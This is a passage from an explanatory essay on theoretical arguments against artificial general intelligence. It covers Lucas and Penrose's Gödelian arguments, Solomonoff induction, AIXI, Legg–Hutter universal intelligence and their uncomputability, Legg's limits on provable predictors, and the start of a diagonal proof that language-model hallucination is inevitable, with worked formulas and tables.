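Even if Lucas's argument were sound, AGI would still be possible, because it does not require a machine to match people at every task. Under the argument, each machine is guaranteed to fail only on its own Gödel sentence and on others constructed in the same way. For a program of any substantial size, the Gödel sentence would be an enormous arithmetical formula that nobody has a practical reason to ask about. Lucas called the question "niggling, even trivial". He expected machines to outdo people in many respects,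 and wrote that we might one day build a machine to simulate any desired piece of mind-like behaviour, but not one that could simulate every piece.

Lucas allowed that people might create artificial minds. Turing had compared brains to a fission pile, which does little below a critical size and a great deal above it, and had suggested that machines might come alive in a similar way once they were complex enough. Lucas agreed that this might happen, but said that something too complex for us to understand through its parts would no longer be a machine in his sense. Its makers would have created a mind, as parents do. This concession is limited, because a program on a digital computer remains a program however complex it becomes, and Lucas's argument would still apply to it. But it shows that he was arguing against a theory about what minds are and did not object to engineers trying to make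 one.

Penrose's position, if correct, would matter to the design of general intelligence. He holds that mathematical understanding is non-computable, that people use the same understanding everywhere else, and that no computer can properly simulate even the outward behaviour it makes possible. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, include among the objections to digital consciousness the claim that consciousness requires an ability beyond Turing computability. They note that anyone who makes this objection must hold that digital systems lack some problem-solving capacity. That is a claim about performance, so it bears on intelligence whether or not a computer could be conscious. But Penrose still has to show that the ability which supposedly lets us see the truth of the Gödel sentence G is also the one we need for medicine, law or engineering,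 since a machine might lack that ability and still do very well in those fields.

Machine mathematics of the kind seen in 2026 does not affect Lucas's claim about what machines can do in principle, even when an AI system does well on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, or writes new proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. Lucas had already granted that machines might surpass us at nearly everything else, and a proof that Lean accepts is a proof within a formal system, so no number of them could contradict Gödel. Such results do count against the practical limit that Penrose's view suggests. They also weaken his case against an algorithm too complicated for us to understand. He found it implausible that natural selection could have produced such an algorithm that was good at mathematics, but training can now produce programs whose makers cannot fully explain how they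 find their proofs.

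## Ideal definitions of intelligence that no computer can run

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and machines cannot. Another argument against AGI starts from mathematical definitions of perfect intelligence. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction in 1964. Marcus Hutter used it in 2000 to define an ideal agent, AIXI, and he and Shane Legg later derived a measure of any agent's intelligence. No algorithm can compute the exact predictions, actions or scores that these definitions require. If the definitions capture what intelligence is, AGI on a computer can look impossible.

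### Solomonoff's mixture

Many rules fit any finite set of observations. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. The rule 2k gives 10 as the next number, while 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Most people answer 10 because the first rule is simpler. Solomonoff induction keeps every rule that fits and gives more weight to the simpler ones, measuring a rule's simplicity by the length of a program that computes it.

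Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the mixture as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which U(p) begins with x.

Here x is the string of symbols observed so far, U is a universal machine that may print forever, U(p) is what it prints when it runs program p, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A program that only adds unused bits to a shorter one is not counted separately. The probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa) / M(x), the total weight of programs whose output begins with xa divided by the total weight of those whose output begins with x.

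A toy version needs only four programs, taken from *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026). The programs print sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Their lengths in bits are not whole numbers because specifying one of three symbols takes about 1.58 bits.

| Program | Output | Length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
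| Print 1 forever | 111111… | 3.58 | 1/12 |
| Repeat 01 | 010101… | 6.17 | 1/72 |
| Follow 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 0 | 012012… | 9.34 | 1/648 |
| Work out each symbol from the previous two | 011011… | 20.43 | 1/1,417,176 |

Before any symbol appears, the first program has 84% of the total weight, so the mixture predicts a 1 with that probability. Suppose the first symbol is 0. This eliminates the first program, and the other three all print 1 next. If a 1 follows, those three each print a different third symbol. The mixture gives 0 a probability of about 90%, 2 about 10%, and 1 about one in 22,000. A 2 would eliminate every program except the third.

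A computer can do this sum because all four programs keep printing. The full mixture also includes programs that may stop printing. A fifth program might print 0 and 1, search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and print 2 only if it finds one. Its weight belongs in M(012) only if the conjecture is false. In general, working out which programs to include means solving the halting problem, which makes M uncomputable. A computer can run all programs side by side and add each one's weight once it has printed x. The total rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to tell how far below M(x) it still is.

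The mixture is attractive because no program in it can beat it by much. The toy mixture gives any sequence at least 1/72 of the probability that "repeat 01" gives it. If we score predictors by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture therefore trails that program by at most log₂ 72 = 6.17 bits in total, however long the sequence. The full mixture has the same kind of guarantee for every computable pattern. Leike and Hutter also cite a result that if a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term that grows like √E.

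### AIXI's choice of action

An agent has to act as well as predict. At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If its lifetime is m steps, it chooses the action aₜ that gives the largest value of

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Each Σ adds up the possible percepts at one step, and each max picks the best action at the next, so the formula looks through every possible future and assumes that the agent will go on choosing well. The last factor says how probable the whole series of percepts is, given the actions:

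ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), summed over all environments ν.

An environment ν is a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts given the agent's actions, and its weight w(ν) is larger for simpler environments. So ξ is Solomonoff's mixture adapted to the case where the agent's actions affect what it perceives.

The searching and adding would take an absurd amount of time, but for a fixed m they are finite. ξ makes the formula uncomputable for the same reason that M is uncomputable, because some of the environments may stall and no algorithm can tell which. AIXI must also compare the values of actions, which a computer can only approximate. If two values are exactly equal, the computer may refine its approximations forever without establishing that they are.

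Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose that a program could choose AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program and gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program would do. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives the full reward at every later step. This environment is computable, so it has some weight w in the mixture. AIXI follows the program and never receives a reward, so it learns to expect less from continuing, and eventually that expected reward falls below w. A different action would be worth at least w, so AIXI's formula would select it, which contradicts the assumption that the program chooses AIXI's actions.

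This is the same construction as `contrary` in the halting proof, with rewards added. Because AIXI is not computable, its mixture also excludes environments that contain a second AIXI. Researchers have tried to close this gap with reflective oracles, described in a later section.

### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

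E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the agent π in μ. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, and simple environments count for more.

The formula is uncomputable because K is uncomputable. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and each V may depend on an unlimited future. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* shows that Υ(π) is π's expected reward in the mixture ξ. AIXI is defined to maximise that reward, so it gets the highest possible score.

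Ordinary programs also have Υ scores. *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. The paper presents Υ as a definition, not a practical test, and compares it with the definition of a random sequence, which mathematicians also state in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check it for many. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes Υ as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

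The ranking depends on which universal machine is used to measure complexity. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) recalls his earlier proof that a suitable choice of machine can make nearly the whole score depend on a single environment. If that environment were chess, Deep Blue would rank near the top.

### How uncomputable they are

Some quantities are more uncomputable than others. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if it is at least limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the agent's choices.

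Solomonoff's M(x) is better than limit-computable, because its approximations never fall. The prediction M(xa) / M(x) divides one rising approximation by another, so the estimate can go up and down before it settles. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this prediction is limit-computable and no better. It also showed that one natural variant, which discards programs that stop printing after finitely many symbols, is not even limit-computable.

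For agents, the result depends on whether we require the best action or accept one whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best. In the table, "one level above" means that the guesses would settle if the computer had an oracle for the halting problem, and "two levels above" means that they would settle only with a still stronger oracle.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
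|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an unlimited future, original definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
| AIXI with an unlimited future, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit-computable |

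Accepting a margin ε helps because the agent no longer has to recognise exact ties. If two actions are worth almost the same, it can take either. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink over time, so that the agent's expected reward approaches the optimum.

The revised definition counts all rewards, whereas the original counted only those in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. The revised definition fixes this and also makes near-optimal behaviour limit-computable.

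Even approximating AIXI to near-optimality is not computable in general. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which one action gives half the maximum reward forever. The other gives the maximum reward if a certain program halts, and otherwise the world eventually ends. If the universal machine gives this environment enough weight, an agent within 1/9 of the optimum would have to choose correctly for every program, which would solve the halting problem. An agent that already knows its environment does not have this problem, as the first row of the table shows. The remaining uncomputability comes from requiring the agent to learn in every environment that a program could describe.

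### From an uncomputable ideal to an impossible AGI

The argument against AGI now goes as follows:

1. AIXI is the correct ideal of general intelligence.
2. No computer can run AIXI.
3. A system has general intelligence only if it attains the ideal.
4. So no computer can have general intelligence.

The third step of the argument is false, and people who state the argument briefly would probably leave it out. Humans are the standard for AGI, and they fall far short of AIXI. For example, a short program can generate digits that look random to everyone who sees them. Solomonoff induction would soon predict those digits, but people never do. This would be true even if brains used some uncomputable process.

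The measure Υ doesn't support the third step either. It assigns a score to every agent, with no threshold that only AIXI can pass, and computer programs can get as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter point out that, for any fixed lifetime, a finite table can contain all of AIXI's choices. Total reward is limited, so rewards in the distant future contribute almost nothing to AIXI's score, and a program with a large enough table loses almost nothing. The theorem rules out a general method for computing these tables, but it doesn't imply a minimum gap between the scores of programs and AIXI's score.

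Chess shows that a program can succeed without reaching the ideal. Perfect chess is computable, since a program can list every possible continuation of the game and work backwards from the final positions. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introduction written as a dialogue, credits Claude Shannon with giving the formula in 1950. Nobody has ever completed the calculation, because there are far too many possible games, and we still don't know whether White can force a win. Deep Blue nevertheless beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though it lost one of the six games. It searched only some of the possible continuations and estimated the value of the positions where it stopped.

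Perfect chess is computable and AIXI is not, but the argument fails despite this difference. A program that would take longer than the age of the universe to run is as useless for playing a game as one that cannot exist, and machines can beat people without either.

### Whether the ideal helps designers

Arbital uses chess to argue that an ideal is worth having even if no computer can run it. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no automaton could play chess, since no move follows from a position by necessity. Shannon understood that a machine could examine the alternatives one by one. It took another 47 years, and new ideas about which branches to skip, before a machine beat the champion, but researchers knew what they were trying to approximate. Arbital credits Solomonoff with doing for learning what Shannon had done for chess. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter,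 2012) makes a similar claim for AIXI, comparing it to a unified theory in physics and treating existing AI methods as approximations to it.

In *Solomonoff Induction* (March 2026), Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal offers much guidance. He starts from a diagonal argument by Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by computing those probabilities at each step and choosing a bit to which the method gave no more than 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. So no computable predictor eventually learns every computable sequence.

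Solomonoff induction learns every computable pattern, but only because it is itself uncomputable. Sterkenburg argues that being limit-computable is little help to someone who has to make a prediction today, because that person must decide when to stop refining the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and, by Putnam's argument, fails to learn some computable pattern. If no program can make it, the procedure cannot be run. Any approximation we can run therefore lacks the universal reliability that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

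Sterkenburg also objects that "approximation" means very little here. For any computable predictor, someone can choose a universal machine and limits on its running time that make the predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. This weakens Hutter's claim about existing methods, because a bad method would also qualify. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather designers examine which assumptions their learning methods rely on and where those assumptions hold.

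Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that Sven Neth published in 2023. Ideal Solomonoff predictors that use different universal machines converge on the same predictions when the data come from a computable source, but these predictors are uncomputable. Computable approximations of them need not converge. Defenders therefore can't rely on the claim that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run.

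I think these criticisms show that the ideal fails as a recipe. A computable mixture still offers a smaller benefit, because it cannot do much worse than its best member. This guarantee holds for a mixture of the four toy programs or of a million programs. It covers only the programs the designer has included, which supports Sterkenburg's advice to think about that choice. His argument gives no reason to doubt that AGI is possible, since people also rely on restrictive assumptions when they learn.

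### Approximations built on purpose

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, where t limits running time and l limits program length. It considers every program of up to l bits that outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. It admits a program only if it finds a proof, in a chosen formal system, that the program's estimate is never too high. Before each action, it runs each admitted program for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates can be proved never too high in that formal system.

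Gödel's theorem applies directly to AIXItl. Some programs may never overestimate their future reward, but AIXItl excludes them if the formal system cannot prove this. Computation time is a much greater obstacle. The time for each step grows like t · 2ˡ, and a program length limit l of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, allows roughly 10³⁰¹ programs.

In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues built a practical Monte Carlo approximation. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of tree-shaped models that predict the next percept from a limited number of recent ones. An efficient algorithm averages over a vast number of these trees, and random sampling of possible futures replaces the exhaustive search. According to Hutter, the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. These were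 small games, and the agent, unlike the ideal, cannot learn every computable pattern. For example, it would treat the digits of π as random, although a short program prints them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, changes the weights instead. It penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long, so a program that takes twice the time to run loses half its weight. Slow programs then contribute so little that a computer can calculate the mixture to any chosen accuracy. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests restating Legg and Hutter's measure in the same way. This approach assumes that the world can be computed quickly. By Putnam's argument, there is also some computable sequence that the speed prior fails to predict.

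### Neural networks as Solomonoff predictors

Since 2024 several groups have asked whether neural networks can approximate Solomonoff induction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes training networks to predict the output of programs run on universal machines, in the hope that the networks would learn a general strategy for finding patterns. It concludes that such data can help networks learn universal prediction strategies. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposes that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method, and reviews evidence for and against this.

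*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims to prove that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's mixture. The proof turns a model into a family of programs that can reproduce a text, and shows that the total weight of these programs is at most M(x). This bound is correct, but it doesn't show that the total is close to M(x). Zenil and colleagues make this objection, and note that a later version of the argument assumes the two are close.

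Zenil and colleagues also gave 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared their predictions with those of a simple rule based on how often each digit had appeared so far. A mixture that gives this rule a tenth of its weight can never trail it by more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. On each model's worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model trailed the rule by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

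The experimenters chose the figure of a tenth themselves, and a mixture that gave the rule less weight could fall further behind. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits behind, as such a mixture would, but others kept losing ground. The test also ignored any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which for one model was as much as 83%. Zenil and colleagues accept that their results don't show that neural networks are incapable of this kind of induction, but the results do count against the claim that ordinary training produces it automatically.

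*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026) examines how far real networks, with their limited training data and imperfect training, are from the ideal predictor. Sterkenburg would still want to know what the comparison explains. He discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which found that some networks favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. He thinks this may be an important fact about those networks, but the algorithm's measure of simplicity is only one of many, and calling it a stand-in for Solomonoff's does not explain why it suits real data.

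## Whether mathematics can find powerful learning algorithms

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Putnam's diagonal argument from the 1950s shows that no method a computer can run will learn every pattern. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that some computable methods learn every pattern up to a given level of complexity, but that past a threshold no proof can identify one. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, concluded in the abstract of an early version that beyond a moderate level of complexity, developing powerful AI algorithms "can only be an experimental science".

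### Putnam's argument against a universal learning rule

Putnam was attacking the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to calculate how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) sets out two conditions that Putnam thought a good prediction rule should meet. Suppose someone draws red and white balls from an urn. First, the rule should discover any computable pattern in the colours, so that the probability it gives to the correct next colour approaches 1 as the pattern continues. Second, people should be able to use the rule. At any point, they should be able to compute how many red balls in a row would raise its probability of another red above one half.

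No rule meets both conditions. We can compute how many red balls are needed to raise the rule's probability for red above one half, supply that many, then supply a white one, and repeat these steps forever. This pattern is computable, but the rule gives red a probability above one half whenever a white ball is due, so its probability for the ball that the pattern requires keeps dropping below one half and never approaches 1. Putnam presented this as an argument that a "cleverest possible" learning machine cannot exist.

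Carnap could give up the second condition, and he had already written in 1950 that his measure of support was not computable in general. Putnam thought a different kind of method would do better, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and accept the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If one of them ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually accept it and never drop it.

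Kevin Kelly and two colleagues pointed out in 1994 that Putnam's method is computable if someone else supplies the hypotheses, but that a program that supplies its own cannot cover every computable pattern. Any list of hypotheses that a program produces either leaves out some patterns or includes rules that at some point fail to give a prediction. Sterkenburg agrees that Putnam's method has the same limitation as Carnap's. Human scientists have it too, unless they invent hypotheses by some process that no computer could follow.

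### A sequence for every predictor

Legg works with sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The predictor may use any amount of time, memory and data, and nobody has to know when the mistakes have stopped.

Even on these generous terms, every predictor p has a computable sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. Starting with no bits, run p on the sequence so far and make the next bit the opposite of its guess. Since p always returns a guess, this never gets stuck. The program that prints the sequence consists of p and a short piece of code that reverses each guess. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity and ω for the sequence, then

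K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the length of the reversing code and does not depend on p.

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always expects the last bit to repeat. A sequence that makes it wrong at every step must begin with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the third bit is 1, and the sequence continues as 101010…

A predictor that expects the bit to switch each time learns 101010… immediately. If it also guesses 0 at the start, its own bad sequence is 111111…, which the repeating predictor learns after one mistake. It is tempting to combine the two by following whichever has made fewer errors so far, and the repeating predictor if they are level. The combination has a bad sequence too:

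| Step | "Repeat" guesses | "Switch" guesses | Errors so far (repeat, switch) | Combined guess | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3, 3 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 10011001…, and the combination predicts every bit wrongly. After the first step, the errors alternate between the two original predictors, so neither learns the sequence. Legg combines all predictors shorter than n bits in the same way and obtains a single sequence, of complexity about n, that none of them can learn.

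Guessing at random does not avoid the problem, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always choose the less likely bit.

### How long a general predictor must be

Short predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), describes another short predictor, which learns every sequence that eventually repeats a fixed block, even if the block is a million random bits. It tries each combination of block length and length of the part before the repetition, and uses the first that fits the data. These examples raise the hope that some short predictor learns every sequence up to a high complexity n.

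The bad sequences rule this out. Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. Its own bad sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. Since p does not learn that sequence, the sequence's complexity must be greater than n. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns everything up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

Predictors close to this minimum do exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever, and write h into the predictor. After seeing k bits, it guesses the next one as follows:

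1. Run all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
2. Discard those whose first k bits differ from the data.
3. Take the first remaining program, in some fixed order, and guess the next bit that it printed. If none remains, guess 0.

At first, the h programs may include some that later stop printing. Once k is large enough, only those that print forever print k + 1 bits, so the predictor waits for exactly those programs. Further data then eliminates every program that prints a different sequence. The number h takes about n bits to write down and the other instructions are short, so the predictor's complexity is at most n plus a term that grows like log n.

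This is Putnam's method with a finite list of hypotheses. It works because someone has supplied h. No algorithm can calculate h for every n, because none can determine in every case which programs will stall.

### Where proofs run out

Suppose we want to prove, in some formal system F, that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. We could write a search program that lists the proofs of F, stops at the first proof that a program has this ability, and prints that program.

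A program that searches F's proofs for a predictor proven to learn every sequence up to complexity n can be short. It needs only the axioms and rules of F, code for listing proofs, and the number n, which takes about log n bits. Anything it prints therefore has a complexity of at most about log n plus a constant. But any predictor that learns all those sequences has a complexity of about n or more. When n is large enough, these bounds conflict, so the search cannot succeed. For every n above some threshold m, infinitely many programs learn all those sequences, but F cannot prove that any particular one does.

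Legg modelled the proof on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. He states the result for any consistent F, but his argument also assumes that the printed program has the ability F proves it has, so F must prove only true statements of this kind. Consistency alone is enough if F can carry out the earlier proof that general predictors are complex. F would then prove both that the printed program has a complexity near n and that a much shorter program prints it, so F would be inconsistent.

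The threshold m depends on F and on the universal machine used to measure complexity. For reasonable choices of both, Legg puts m "in the order of 1000" bits, though he gives no calculation. Every serious AI program is far longer, so if m limited the length of programs, mathematicians could prove almost nothing about AI.

But m limits the range of sequences that a program can be proved to learn, however long the program is. Legg's thesis illustrates this with a chart of algorithms' complexity against their power. Simple but powerful algorithms do not exist, so one corner of the chart is empty. A horizontal line marks the power above which proofs are impossible, and long programs can lie below it. A program may also have remarkable abilities that are easy to prove, as long as they fall short of learning *every* sequence up to complexity n. For example, the repeating-block predictor learns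 infinitely many sequences, some of them enormously complex, and the proof takes a few lines.

### From unprovable predictors to experimental AI

Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, because they must predict which actions will be rewarded. He concludes that the most powerful agents must be complex and that nobody can discover them mathematically. In the published paper, he is more cautious about research practice than in the early abstract, and expects the development of very general predictors to become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

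The theorem prevents us from certifying a general predictor in F, but we can still write one down, so "discover" is too strong a word. For n = 1000, h is between 0 and 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1. Putting each possible value into the recipe above gives about 2 × 10³⁰¹ explicit programs. The one with the correct value learns every sequence up to complexity 1000, but we cannot prove in F which one that is. If the value is too high, the program eventually waits forever for output that never comes. If it is too low, the program may stop waiting before the right hypothesis has printed enough bits.

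Experiments could not identify such a program either. A predictor that has made a million mistakes on a sequence may still learn it later, and one that has not yet answered may still do so. A long run of correct guesses does not rule out a later mistake. No finite set of tests can confirm or refute the claim that a program learns every sequence up to complexity n, so the theorem is no reason to prefer experiment to mathematics. Experimenters succeed by asking easier questions, such as how often a program correctly predicts the next word in a collection of ordinary text, and mathematicians can do the same.

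An AGI would also probably never need such a general predictor. Legg shows that the sequences which require long predictors are extremely hard to compute. He describes a short predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and match the data, and uses the first of them to predict the next bit. This predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

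Every program that generates a sequence this short predictor cannot learn must therefore exceed the limit of 2ⁿ steps again and again. At the 100th bit, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. The same argument works with 2 to the power 2ⁿ or any other computable limit. An AGI would not come across these sequences in its work unless nature can do things that computers cannot do even with absurd amounts of time.

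This defence has a weakness, because the short predictor is too slow to use. After only 50 bits it would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess, or 160,000 years on the same computer. A predictor fast enough to use will still have a sequence it fails to predict, and that sequence is just as fast to generate, because reversing each guess takes almost no extra computation. Legg himself notes that his lower bound on complexity also holds for measures that count time or memory.

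So any practical predictor fails on some sequence that a computer could easily produce. For the repeating predictor, this was the ordinary sequence 101010…. For a predictor that already handles ordinary patterns, the sequence is likely to look strange, and would most obviously come from an opponent running a copy of the predictor. No one has proved that people don't also fail on such sequences, and a machine can match people even if it fails on some.

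### Narrower problems

Legg ends his paper by looking for a more manageable problem. Giving the predictor an oracle would only make it less realistic. Limiting the time to generate each bit makes learning trivial in theory, because his slow predictor then learns everything. Limiting the generator's memory has the same effect, since a machine with finite memory and no input eventually repeats itself. He suggests restricting both the generators and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it does. He expects this to be much harder to analyse.

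Legg returned to the subject with two colleagues in 2008. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) concludes that there is "no hope" for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data. That is right if "any" means "every", but the paper leaves out the result about computing time, so its readers do not find out how hard the troublesome sequences are to generate.

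The first half of the same paper shows how much mathematics can do with a restricted problem. Consider a learner that weights hypotheses as Solomonoff's mixture does, but works from a list chosen by its designer. Assume that one hypothesis on the list is true, and that its starting weight is w. If the learner averages all the predictions according to their weights, its expected total error over an unlimited future is at most

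ln(1/w),

where error means a standard measure of distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. If it relies only on the hypothesis with the greatest weight, the bound is 21/w. With w = 1/1000, the first bound is about 7 and the second is 21,000. The second method often does much better than its bound, but Legg and colleagues note that in some cases its error really is that large.

This result gives designers a reason to average over the listed hypotheses instead of picking one. It depends on the true hypothesis being on the list, and this kind of learner can fail badly when it is not. Still, the proof covers an unlimited future and a whole class of learners, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent it.

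Legg's thesis contains a learning algorithm that was derived mathematically. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to estimate how much future reward follows from each state of an environment. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the old state towards the reward it received plus a discounted estimate for the new state. The size of the adjustment depends on a number called the learning rate, which researchers usually choose by trial and error. Working from unpublished notes by Marcus Hutter, Legg solved for the estimates that minimise squared error. The solution resembles the standard method but replaces the hand-picked learning rate with a formula, which makes a larger adjustment when the program has visited the old state less often than the new one.

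Legg had derived the new rule mathematically, and he then tested it on a random walk through 21 states, with a reward of 1 for leaving one end and −1 for leaving the other. It learned faster than the standard method and ended with more accurate estimates, even though he had tuned two of the standard method's settings by hand. He admitted that he had no clear intuition for one part of his formula. The work began as an attempt to scale down AIXI, and it is a modest success of a kind that his theorems don't rule out.

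### Two kinds of experiment

Readers on an internet forum have drawn opposite conclusions from the 2006 paper. One quoted it against people who see Solomonoff induction as a guide to machine intelligence. Another replied that the paper shows only that very general prediction algorithms must be large and complex, which an admirer of Solomonoff can accept. This reply describes the theorem about complexity fairly but leaves out the one about proofs.

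Another participant quoted the early abstract to argue that intelligence comes from trying things out in the world, so a machine could not become much more intelligent by introspection alone. An opponent answered that building an intelligent agent is essentially a mathematical problem and that a virtual world would provide all the experience the agent needs. The paper supports neither side, because it concerns how researchers can establish that an algorithm is powerful, not how much contact with an environment an agent needs. Every predictor in the paper learns from data, including those that nobody can certify.

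### Whether the theorem explains deep learning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, did develop largely by experiment. Researchers tried network designs and training methods, kept what worked, and often had no theory to explain the results until later, if at all. Legg seems to have predicted this correctly.

His theorem is a poor explanation of it, though. The theorem applies only to proofs that a program learns every sequence up to some high complexity, and deep learning researchers were not looking for such proofs. They want to know why a particular network performs well on data it was not trained on, or whether a design change will help. Nobody has shown that the answers are unprovable. Researchers also relied on experiment long before their programs became complex. The standard temporal-difference method fits in about a dozen lines, but they still had to tune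 its learning rate by hand.

Trained networks are very long programs, which makes the theorem about complexity seem to fit deep learning better. But most of that length comes from the training data and the random numbers used to start the training, and the code that trains the network can be fairly short. Legg infers that no elegant and highly general theory of prediction exists if the theory has to describe a predictor completely. A short theory of how to train a predictor does not have to describe it completely, because the data can supply the rest.

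Before he brings in Gödel, Legg makes the simpler point that complex prediction algorithms will be very difficult to analyse in practice. This explains the history of deep learning much better than his theorem does. A network with billions of parameters is hard to reason about but easy to run on test data. The difficulty of analysis can also shrink as mathematical tools improve, whereas the threshold in his theorem would stay the same for a fixed formal system.

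## What a question-answering system must get wrong or leave unanswered

For every predictor, Legg built a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same construction to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and some have concluded that these models can never stop making things up. A 2025 theorem shows that systems that may answer "don't know" instead of guessing must leave open some questions that people can answer in a few lines.

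### Truths defined to contradict the model

A language model hallucinates, in the usual sense, when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines the term formally so that it can be used in a proof. The paper treats a language model as a program that returns some output for every string of text. In its "formal world", a computable function f gives the one correct output f(s) for each input s. The model trains on pairs (s, f(s)), with no limit on the number of pairs or the training time. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f(s) on at least one input s.

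Suppose that a program can list some collection of language models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. Number the possible questions as well. Then define the correct answer to question k as something that none of the first k models on the list would output. In a toy version, all the answers are numbers, and the correct answer is one more than the largest number that the first k models give:

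| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 10 |

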